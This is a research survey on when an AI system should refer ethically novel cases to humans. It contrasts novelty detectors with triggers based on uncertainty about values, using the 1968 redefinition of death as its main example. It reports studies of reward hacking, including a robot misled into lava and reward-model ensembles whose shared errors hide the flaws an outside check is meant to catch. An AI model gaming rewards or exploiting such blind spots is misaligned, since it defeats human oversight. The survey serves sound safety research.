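Suppose a hospital in 1967 has a program that reads each patient's heart rate, blood pressure, temperature and breathing rate, and predicts whether the patient is stable or getting worse. One patient is on a ventilator with normal vital signs and no brain function. Another is recovering from a routine operation, but their new monitor reports blood pressure in kilopascals instead of millimetres of mercury, so a normal reading of 120 is recorded as 16.

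If blood pressures in the training data average 120 with a standard deviation of 15, the ventilated patient's reading of 118 is 0.1 standard deviations below average, and the routine patient's reading of 16 is 6.9 below. The table shows the probable result for each kind of score.

| Score | Ventilated patient | Routine patient, new monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Density model | Familiar | Very novel |
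| Likelihood ratio | Familiar | Novel, if the second model allows for such readings |
| Feature distance | Familiar, close to other stable patients | Novel, if the features preserve the odd reading |
| Energy | Familiar, with a high logit for "stable" | Uncertain |

If the density model uses a normal distribution for blood pressure, this reading alone lowers the routine patient's log-likelihood by 24 nats. The ventilated patient's readings are all near the average, where the density is highest.

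A likelihood ratio cannot help much with the ventilated patient even if engineers have anticipated such cases. If these patients have normal vital signs, a second model trained on them will give almost the same densities as the first, and the ratio will be close to 1.

The energy score is hard to predict for the routine patient because a blood pressure of 16 looks like a medical emergency. The network may give "getting worse" a very high logit, which would lower the energy and make the record appear familiar. For the ventilated patient, the network is likely to predict "stable", which may be correct, but the program was not designed to determine whether the patient is alive.

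### When the accepted answer changes

Even a complete medical record would not show a change in how people judge what it records. In August 1968, *A Definition of Irreversible Coma*, a report by a Harvard Medical School committee, proposed treating permanent loss of brain function as death. Patients met its criteria if they showed no response to stimuli, no movement or unaided breathing, and no reflexes. A flat recording of the brain's electrical activity further confirmed this. Doctors had to rule out low body temperature and sedative drugs, and repeat the tests at least 24 hours later.

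The committee advised doctors to declare a patient dead before turning off the ventilator. Otherwise, they would be turning it off on someone who was still legally alive. The change therefore affected what doctors could do to a patient whose condition was the same as before.

This is concept shift, because the patient's record stays the same while the accepted answer changes from "alive" to "dead". No score calculated from the record can detect that change, even if the score comes from a perfect model of the records.

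The accepted answer can change even for a single patient. In May 1968 surgeons in Virginia removed the heart of Bruce Tucker, who had had a brain haemorrhage after a fall. They did not have his family's consent, and the family sued for wrongful death. Clinton reports that the surgeons won in 1972 on the grounds that the state of Tucker's brain meant he was already dead. No US court had accepted that definition of death before.

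The answer can also differ between places. De Georgia notes that British doctors came to define death as the loss of function in the brainstem, which controls breathing and consciousness. A patient with some electrical activity elsewhere in the brain could therefore be dead in Britain and alive in the United States. A detector would give the same record the same score in both countries.

Engineers could add the date to each record, but every new date lies outside the training data, so the detector might flag everything. A better way to find concept shift is to compare the system's answers with recent human decisions. If doctors start to declare death in patients whom the system lists as alive, something has changed. The comparison requires people to keep judging some cases that the detector does not flag.

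### Ordinary inputs that add up

Many inputs that are each unremarkable can also raise a new ethical question together. Suppose a program approves requests for security cameras in a city with 1,000 street corners, and each camera covers one corner. Someone who passes 50 corners a day is filmed an average of 0.05 times a day if there is one camera, 5 times if there are 100, and 50 times if there are 1,000. If all 1,000 cameras are linked to face recognition, whoever holds the footage can reconstruct most people's movements, including visits to a clinic or a political meeting. Whether anyone may do this is a different question from whether a shop may film its own door.

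The thousandth request looks just like the first, so a detector that scores each request separately will accept them all. A typicality test on a batch of requests would not help, because the average of ordinary likelihoods is also ordinary.

A detector that scored the whole network could flag an unprecedented number of linked cameras. But its designers would have to count the cameras, and they would probably do so only if they already suspected that the total mattered. The detector could still miss slow growth. If the network grows by 10% a year and engineers retrain the detector every year, each new total is only slightly higher than the last, yet after 25 years the city has almost 11 times as many cameras.

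The number of patients also mattered in the ventilator case. One patient on a ventilator occupies one bed, but by 1968 there were enough such patients for the Harvard committee to cite the burden on others who needed the beds.

### One detail that reverses a verdict

The philosopher Jonathan Dancy defends the holism of reasons, the view that a fact that counts in favour of something in one case may count for nothing in another, or count against it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* gives the example of an object that looks red, which is normally a reason to believe that it is red. But if you have taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, it is a reason to believe that the object is blue. Similarly, the fact that an act is illegal is usually a reason not to do it, but it can be a reason to do it as a protest against an unjust law.

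Similarly, a heartbeat is conclusive evidence of life for most patients. In the Harvard committee's view, it no longer is when a ventilator supplies the oxygen and the brain has permanently stopped functioning, even though the heart rate may be 75 beats per minute in both cases.

A distance score does not reflect which entries in a record affect the verdict. In a long record, ordinary variation in the other entries can hide one unusual entry, even if that entry changes what all the others mean.

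Many philosophers reject holism or doubt that it matters much. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016), some critics argue that the full reason includes its context, so the reason itself never switches between counting for and counting against something. Others accept holism but say that general principles can still describe how context changes a reason. Neither reply helps the detector, because one entry in a patient's file can still reverse the conclusion even under a general principle such as "A heartbeat shows that a patient is alive, unless a machine maintains the breathing and the brain has permanently stopped."

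Experiments on everyday rules show similar reversals. *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2022) analysed the answers of 301 people who judged reasons for jumping a queue at a deli, an airport or a bathroom. Some of the 25 scenarios differed in only one detail, such as whether a traveller's flight left in 20 minutes or in three hours. No simple rule explained the answers. Of the questions asked about each scenario, the one most closely related to people's verdicts was how things would go if everyone in that situation jumped the queue, which readers have to infer because the scenarios don't state it.

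*When to Make Exceptions* (Jin, Levine and colleagues, 2022) collected 148 scenarios about breaking three rules. Only 4.65% of people said that a traveller whose flight left in three hours could skip the queue, while 88.37% said that a diabetic customer who urgently needed sugar could. The 66 queue scenarios averaged 60 words each and used only 327 different words in total, but people allowed the exception in exactly half of them.

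Most people could decide these cases easily, so they are not ethically novel. But they count against the assumption that an input close to settled cases should get the same answer. Plaut, Zhu and Russell's guarantee for agents with a mentor depends on a version of this assumption, which they call local generalization. A detector that measures similarity by wording could accept the traveller's request because it resembles the diabetic customer's.

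### New technology and new words

Philosophers with very different views accept the principle of supervenience, which holds that two situations cannot differ morally without also differing in some non-moral way. A detector with a complete description of two morally different situations would therefore always have some difference to find. In the case of concept shift, the difference lies in the law and in medical opinion, which a patient's record leaves out. Even with a complete description, the difference may be small or hard to pick out among the many that have no moral importance.

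The first ventilated patients could have been much further from the training data than ordinary patients. Suppose measures of heart and brain function have a correlation of 0.99 in that data. A patient one standard deviation above average on heart function and one below on brain function then has a squared Mahalanobis distance of 200, compared with about 1 for a patient one above on both. The combination of heart and brain function that raised a new moral question also broke a strong statistical pattern, so a detector with both measurements would have flagged it.

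A detector might not have flagged such patients as unfamiliar for long. By 1968 Schwab had reported on 90 of them. If all 90 were in the training data, a nearest-neighbour detector that used the 50th closest example would probably rate the next one as familiar. But collecting more records can make a case statistically familiar without settling the moral question, which here was whether the condition itself was death. Knowing that these patients went on to die did not settle it. In a later study, 185 of 187 patients who were in a coma, could not breathe unaided and had no electrical brain activity died of cardiac arrest, and the other two had taken drugs. The French neurologists Mollaret and Goulon had seen the same outcome in the 1950s and still hesitated to call the condition death.

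New questions also tend to come with new words. In 1959 Mollaret and Goulon named the condition *coma dépassé*, meaning "beyond coma". A language model trained on earlier medical reports would have assigned the phrase a low probability, so a detector run on doctors' notes could have flagged a patient whose vital signs looked normal. "Brain death" and "heart transplant" would have been similar clues.

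But new terms may appear only after the moral question has arisen. Schwab asked the question five years before the French term appeared, and an early report could have described the patient with familiar words such as "coma" and "respirator". Describing the security cameras might never require a new term. New terms are also common in medicine, and most name drugs, devices and tests that raise no new moral question.

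### Moral distinctions in learned features

A language model could represent moral distinctions more directly. People often describe and judge each other's actions in writing, so a network trained to predict text may learn which details matter to them. Its features could then separate two situations described in nearly identical words.

Jiang, Hwang and colleagues trained a language model called Delphi on 1.7 million human judgments about everyday situations for *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021). Delphi judged that killing a bear was wrong, that killing one to save a child was acceptable, and that killing one to please a child was wrong. The last two descriptions differ by one word. Delphi gave the right judgment on 92.8% of examples it had not seen in training.

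Those examples came from the same collection as the training data. Delphi was right on 61.3% of Jin and colleagues' rule-breaking scenarios, where always answering "no" would have scored 60.8%. Delphi is several generations old, so its scores don't indicate what current models can do. But the gap between its scores on the two tests shows that a model can learn many fine moral distinctions and still fail on other kinds of case.

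In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) tested whether six language models could find the morally relevant details of a scenario for themselves. They first used 12 published scenarios whose writers had already left out most irrelevant details. People who compared pairs of answers rated four of the models significantly better than members of the public at identifying what mattered morally, and none significantly worse. On 12 new scenarios with less morally loaded language and more irrelevant detail, three models did significantly worse than the public and none did significantly better. Based on the fitted scores, judges would prefer Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer to the human one about 53% of the time on the published scenarios and 41% on the new ones.

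The comparison somewhat favoured the public, because the researchers chose the best of several human answers to each scenario but used each model's first answer. The sample of 12 scenarios about personal dilemmas was also small, and newer models have replaced all six models. Still, a referral system would receive raw records and conversations, which are more like the new scenarios than the published ones.

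A novelty score may not reflect moral distinctions even if the model's features contain them. A distance measure combines every direction in the feature space, and differences in language or format can be far larger than a difference in what is at stake, as the false alarms over harmless Swahili conversations showed. The ugly duckling theorem implies that someone has to choose which features count. Designers can give moral features more weight only if they know which features those are, and this is one reason to base a referral trigger on a model of values instead.

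### How strongly the two are linked

None of these studies compared novelty scores with ratings of ethical novelty, so their evidence about the link is indirect. Jin and colleagues came closest. They tested whether scenarios with similar wording got similar verdicts from InstructGPT, an early language model. The correlation was only 0.19 across all pairs of scenarios, but it was 0.90 for scenarios that mentioned a bathroom and −0.87 for those that mentioned "hundred", so how well similar wording predicted similar verdicts depended heavily on the topic. However, the verdicts came from a model, and a scenario can get a different verdict without raising a new ethical question.

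The many historical examples of new technology raising moral questions are a biased sample. People remember the ventilator because doctors noticed the question it raised. They are less likely to remember new devices that raised none, and cannot list the questions that nobody noticed because the inputs looked ordinary.

In a fairer test, researchers would train a detector on hospital records up to a certain year and then use it to score all the later ones. Ethicists who had not seen the scores would judge which of the later cases raised a new ethical question. They could not rely on disagreement alone to identify these cases, because people also disagree about questions that are centuries old.

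Even if statistical novelty is strongly linked to ethical novelty, it might not make a good trigger, because ethically novel decisions are probably rare. If they make up one decision in 1,000 and a detector is 50 times as likely to flag one of them as it is to flag any other decision, only about one referral in 21 raises a new moral question.

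## Triggers based on uncertainty about values

A referral trigger can monitor the system's values instead of its inputs, and refer a case when those values give no clear answer, even if the input looks ordinary. For example, a trigger that compared the heart-based and brain-based rules for death would refer even the hundredth patient with a heartbeat and no brain function, because the two rules would still disagree.

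### Inverse reward design

Designers usually give an agent a reward function, which scores outcomes, and the agent treats it as a complete statement of what they want. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that the agent treat it as evidence about what the designers want. In the paper's example, a designer programs a robot to reach a target quickly and prefer dirt paths to grass. The designer never thinks of lava, but the robot later comes across some.

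The reward for a route $\xi$ is $w^\top \phi(\xi)$, where $\phi(\xi)$ counts how much of each terrain the route crosses and $w$ lists the value of each terrain. The method assumes that designers tend to state rewards that lead to good behaviour in the environment they have in mind. If the true values are $w^*$, the chance that a designer who is thinking of the training map $\tilde{M}$ states the values $\tilde{w}$ is

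$P(\tilde{w} \mid w^*, \tilde{M}) \propto \exp(\beta\, w^{*\top} \tilde{\phi})$,

where $\tilde{\phi}$ is the average terrain count when the robot follows $\tilde{w}$ on that map, and $\beta$ is how reliably the designer chooses well. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that some other set of values $w$ is the true one:

$P(w^* = w \mid \tilde{w}, \tilde{M}) \propto \dfrac{\exp(\beta\, w^\top \tilde{\phi})}{\tilde{Z}(w)}\, P(w)$.

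Here $P(w)$ is the robot's initial belief, and $\tilde{Z}(w)$ adds up the same exponential for every reward the designer could have stated.

The robot can learn something about the value of grass from the stated reward, because a different value would have led to different routes on the training map. No route on that map crosses lava, so the lava count is zero in every term and the value of lava doesn't affect the calculation. If the robot initially considers −10, 0 and 10 equally likely values for lava, it still does afterwards.

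Those three values average 0, so a robot that maximised its expected reward would treat lava as harmless. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot sample possible rewards and choose the route with the highest worst-case reward. Suppose the robot loses 1 point per step, a four-step shortcut crosses one square of lava, and an eight-step detour avoids it. The shortcut scores −4 on average but −14 in the worst case, while the detour always scores −8, so the robot takes the detour.

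### Four tests in Lavaland

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method on a grid they call Lavaland. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test map was 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. They compared how often a robot using the method and a robot that took the stated reward literally entered lava.

| Condition | What the stated reward uses | How lava misleads a literal robot |
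|---|---|---|
| Side effects | One indicator for each of the four terrains | The value stated for lava made no difference in training, so it may be wrong |
| Reward hacking | Six indicators, three from each of two sensors | Lava looks like the target to one sensor and like grass to the other |
| Raw observations | 50 numbers per square, whose distribution depends on the terrain | A formula fitted to 1,000 samples of dirt, grass and target gives lava an arbitrary value |
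| Classifier output | A label of dirt, grass or target for each square | The classifier may label lava as the target |

In the first two conditions, the researchers picked the stated reward at random. In the last two, it was +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass.

The robot using inverse reward design entered lava less often than the literal robot with both kinds of indicator. The results were similar with raw observations, where nothing in the data was labelled as lava. With classifier output, every method did much worse. The classifier was fairly likely to misclassify at least one lava square as the target. Inverse reward design also had to approximate the classifier's behaviour with a simple linear reward before it could identify where that reward was uncertain.

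The method works only if the robot's features distinguish lava from other terrain and its candidate rewards include something close to the true one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that it would probably fail if the robot recorded terrain as red, green and blue colour values, because no linear combination of the three is likely to match the true reward. Similarly, the 1967 hospital program records only vital signs, so its candidate rules could not include one that depends on brain function.

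Given measurements of both heart and brain function, the method could have flagged Schwab's patient, because the two had always agreed before, as the two sensors had in the reward-hacking test.

Lava is also statistically novel, and the method can be as indiscriminate as a novelty detector. A harmless new paving stone also has an unknown value unless the designer has told the robot that paving does not matter. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their cautious robot would avoid a giant pot of gold. They expect that the robot will need to ask the designer follow-up questions, which would make uncertainty about the reward a reason for referral.

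### Disagreement among reward models

Nobody can list every reward that fits the human judgments used to train a language model. Engineers can instead train several reward models, networks that learn from those judgments to score responses, and look for responses that the models score differently. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) uses the standard deviation of the scores to detect out-of-distribution responses. If four models score one response 6, 7, 7 and 8 and another 3, 5, 9 and 11, both responses average 7, but their standard deviations are 0.7 and 3.2.

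*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) reports that ten reward models trained on the same data disagreed substantially about identical responses in standard tests of chat, safety and reasoning. A trigger based on disagreement would therefore need a threshold above this normal level.

Uncertainty can still help choose which cases to refer. In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) sent pairs of responses to a stronger language model when the reward model was unsure which response was better. This worked significantly better than sending random pairs at the same cost.

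How engineers measure uncertainty matters a great deal. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) compared ways to choose which prompts to send to a better judge. Choosing prompts where the first judge's scores were close together captured only 5% of the possible gain, while choosing those where that judge gave the widest 95% confidence intervals captured 26%.

Disagreement among models is an imperfect measure of distance from the training data. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) notes that models often disagree more where training data are sparse, but treats disagreement as a sign of uncertainty, not a complete anomaly score. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) compared language models trained with different strengths of a setting that keeps a model close to its starting point. As the strength increased, responses moved steadily closer to the reward model's training data, but disagreement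 among the reward models also rose steadily.

A spread of scores can also indicate that people disagree about a question. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) describes a single model that predicts a range of possible scores for each response. Its predictions split into separate peaks more often when human raters had disagreed. A trigger that used this spread might refer an old dispute to humans, such as whether a doctor may end a dying patient's life, but miss a new question that no one has rated.

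### When the models are wrong together

Reward models that learn from similar data can make the same mistake, and then they do not disagree. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, split each model's error into a part $c$ that all the models share and a part $u$ of its own. If these parts are independent and there are $J$ models, then

$\text{variance of the average score's error} = \mathrm{Var}(c) + \dfrac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{J}$,

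$\text{expected disagreement} = \dfrac{J-1}{J}\,\mathrm{Var}(u)$,

where disagreement is the variance of the scores around their average. The shared error does not appear in the second formula. Suppose five models have a shared error with a variance of 4 and individual errors with a variance of 1. The expected disagreement is 0.8, and the variance of the average score's error is 4.2. If they instead have no shared error and individual errors with a variance of 4, disagreement rises to 3.2 but the error variance falls to 0.8. The group that agrees more is much less reliable.

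Afrin and Shihab prove that the scores alone cannot reveal a shared error without further assumptions. If all five models score a response 8, its true quality could be 8, or it could be 3 with a shared error of 5. Only an outside check can distinguish these possibilities, so people would have to review some cases where the models agree.

Shared errors are common. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested language models as judges that pick the better of two responses. Among ten judges built from open-weight models, the average correlation between errors was 0.21. The ten judges provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges, according to the formula $n/(1 + (n-1)\bar{\rho})$, where $n$ is the number of judges and $\bar{\rho}$ is the average correlation.

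Three more accurate judges, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as expected by chance, and together provided only as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. Using different companies' models did not help much, since errors were about as correlated across companies as among three Gemini models from Google. Adding five weaker judges to six frontier ones raised the equivalent number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8.

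A shared error may be harder to find on a new moral question than in these tests, which had known answers. Reward models trained on judgments from before 1954 might all have learned that a beating heart means life, and would then have agreed about Schwab's patient. Inverse reward design does not depend on which rule training happens to produce, because it considers every rule in its list that fits the evidence, but someone has to supply a list that includes the right rule.

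### When concepts splinter

In the AXRP interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, the AI safety researcher gives a more general account of how values stop giving clear guidance. Armstrong uses "model splintering" for what happens when the concepts behind a goal break down as the world, or someone's understanding of it, changes. One example is honour. The word has covered reputation, chastity, personal integrity, revenge and the right to go first, and people in honour cultures experienced these as one thing. If Homer had programmed a machine to increase honour, it would now have to work out which of them to increase.

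A value splinters when there is more than one natural way to extend it, and these give different answers in new situations. Suppose a program counts living patients. Let $h$ be 1 if a patient's heart is beating and 0 if not, and let $b$ be the same for brain function. As long as $h$ and $b$ are always equal, the rule

$R = \alpha h + (1 - \alpha) b$

gives the right count for any $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. For a patient with $h = 1$ and $b = 0$, the rule gives $\alpha$, so the patient could count as alive, dead or anything in between.

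Armstrong proposes to detect this by looking for reasonable extensions of the original goal that conflict. The system would become more cautious as the conflict grew, and could ask people which extension they meant. It should compare each new situation with the original training environment, not just with its latest update, because each small step can seem to have an obvious extension even when the whole change does not. This might help with the city's security cameras, where a detector retrained every year misses slow growth.

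Even without labels, new data can show which features no longer occur together. Armstrong's company built a test from pictures of smiling faces with the word "happy" written on them and unsmiling faces with "sad". When later pictures mix the faces and words, the system has to generate more than one candidate for its goal, such as smiles or the word "happy". In *Reward splintering for AI design*, Armstrong wants an AI to check with people only at first, and to continue by itself once they can no longer give guidance.

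Almost any change could count as splintering. The AXRP interviewer, Daniel Filan, points out that the Bitcoin blockchain keeps getting longer, and that in principle any value could reverse when the chain reaches a new length. Armstrong agrees that splintering happens constantly, but says few extensions are useful or acceptable. He adds that people can easily tell the blockchain is irrelevant. A detector would need some of that human judgment to avoid constant false alarms.

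Armstrong is fairly optimistic about how people extend their values. *Beyond the human training distribution* describes a hypothetical AI that runs a company and makes semi-sentient teddy bears, partly from cloned human brain tissue. Few people have considered whether this is wrong, and Armstrong expects many to want more information before they decide. Their answers may depend on which analogy they think of first, but Armstrong thinks such answers rarely turn out disastrously when people have to act on them. In the AXRP interview, Armstrong cites the path from "all men are created equal" to votes for women as a successful extension.

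If Armstrong is right, it is reasonable to refer ethically novel cases to people even when they have no settled answer. But we judge past extensions of our values by the values they produced, which makes them look successful. Such extensions can also be slow. The US Constitution did not guarantee women the vote until 1920, 144 years after the Declaration of Independence, while a referral may need an answer within minutes. Even with time to consider its case, the Arkansas court applied the old answer.

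### Trusting rules less in new situations

A system can also respond to novelty by changing how much weight it gives to different moral theories. Szabo and Modgil (2025), in *Accounting for Context*, propose lowering credence, or confidence, in rule-based theories in situations the rules did not anticipate. Their example is an ambulance that must enter a park that bans vehicles. The ban protects pedestrians, and whoever wrote it was not thinking of emergencies.

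In one version of their method, each theory $t$ has an initial credence $c(t)$, and a factor $g(x, t)$ between 0 and 1 expresses how well the theory applies to action $x$ in this context. The adjusted credence is

$c_x(t) = \dfrac{g(x,t)\, c(t)}{\sum_{t'} g(x,t')\, c(t')}$.

Suppose a system has 60% credence in a rule-based theory and 40% in one that judges actions by their consequences. The rule-based theory gives 3 points to keeping the ambulance out and 0 to letting it in, and the other theory gives them 0 and 4 respectively. Weighted by credence, keeping it out scores higher, at 1.8 to 1.6. If novelty reduces the rule-based theory's factor to 0.1 for both actions, the system's credence in that theory falls to 13%, and letting the ambulance in scores higher, at about 3.5 to 0.4.

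Because the factors can differ between actions, the system may choose one action over another that every theory ranks higher. Szabo and Modgil give the example of a firefighting robot that can save either a patient or a store of insulin. Both theories score the insulin higher, by 1 to 0 and by 4 to 3. The robot's limited computing power makes most of these evaluations unreliable, but the 3 comes from a simple rule and keeps its full factor. The adjusted scores are 2.2 for the insulin and 2.61 for the patient, so the robot saves the patient. Szabo and Modgil accept this result as a form of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every group reverses when the groups are combined.

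The method does not detect novelty, so something else has to set the factors. It is also a poor referral trigger as it stands, because rescaling the credences can hide a drop in all of them. A new situation can make consequences hard to predict as well, and Szabo and Modgil recommend lower credence in consequence-based theories when that happens. If both factors fall to 0.1, rescaling returns the credences to 60% and 40%, the same as in a routine case. But the total before rescaling drops from 1 to 0.1, so a system could refer a case when that total is low.

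### Moral dilemmas and language models

Language models can also decide when to refer a moral question to a human. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested six of them on dilemmas from the Moral Machine, an experiment that asked people whom a self-driving car should save. In one dilemma, the car can either kill two elderly pedestrians who are crossing legally or swerve and kill its three passengers. As in their other tests, each model predicted the human answer and then chose whether to escalate, sometimes with a hint about a simple rule's accuracy.

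| Model | Escalated with hint | Escalated without hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 68.3% | 70.6% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 93.4% | 91.3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.0% | 94.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 97.7% | 99.9% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.5% | 93.5% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 98.2% | 100.0% |

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju conclude that the models recognise that such dilemmas have no objectively correct answer, but the models may only be responding to the form of the question. Every case asks whom a car should kill, and a model that escalated every choice between lives would produce much the same results. These questions are contested but not new, as philosophers have discussed similar trolley problems since the 1960s. Accuracy does not seem to drive the escalations either. Without the hint, Mixtral's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 39.5%, yet it escalated slightly less often.

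A model's moral decisions can also depend on wording. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) tested nine models on three dilemmas, including one about an agent that detects a chemical leak and must either intervene or wait for a human. The study used five paraphrases that kept every morally relevant detail, and ran each 100 times at each of five levels of stakes. For eight of the nine models, paraphrasing alone changed how often the model took a given action by more than 50 percentage points in at least one case, and the largest change was 99 points. A referral that depends this much on wording could be a response to an unusual phrase.

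### A test with matched pairs

Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by comparing pairs of cases that differ only in statistical novelty with pairs that differ only in ethical novelty. Suppose a system has learned from medical judgments made before 1954 and must classify a patient as alive or dead. The starting case is a patient on a ventilator with a heartbeat and normal brain activity. The table shows how three triggers should respond when researchers change the patient's record.

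| Change to the record | Ideal trigger | Novelty detector | Trigger that refers all life-and-death questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Act | Act | Refer |
| Same facts in an unfamiliar language | Act | Refer | Refer |
| No heartbeat and no brain activity | Act | Act | Refer |
| Heartbeat but no brain activity | Refer | Act | Refer |

The third case changes the answer from "alive" to "dead" without raising a new question, so it tests whether a trigger responds to any morally important change. To keep the fourth case statistically familiar, the researchers would have to give the detector many similar records that don't include a doctor's conclusion about whether the patient was alive.

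A simple measure is the referral rate for the ethical change minus the rate for the statistical one. It would be 100 percentage points for the ideal trigger, −100 for the novelty detector and 0 for the trigger that refers everything. Researchers could use several paraphrases and repeated runs, as Libert and colleagues did, so that the result does not depend on one lucky wording.

Two cases may look equally familiar to one detector but not to another, so the researchers should check each pair with several detectors. Today's language models were also trained on text about brain death, so the ventilator cases would test their recall. The researchers would need either to use a model trained only on older text or to invent new questions, worded without unusual terms that would mark them as new. They should also include old disputes such as euthanasia, because a trigger that refers these as often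 as the new questions may be responding to disagreement instead of novelty.
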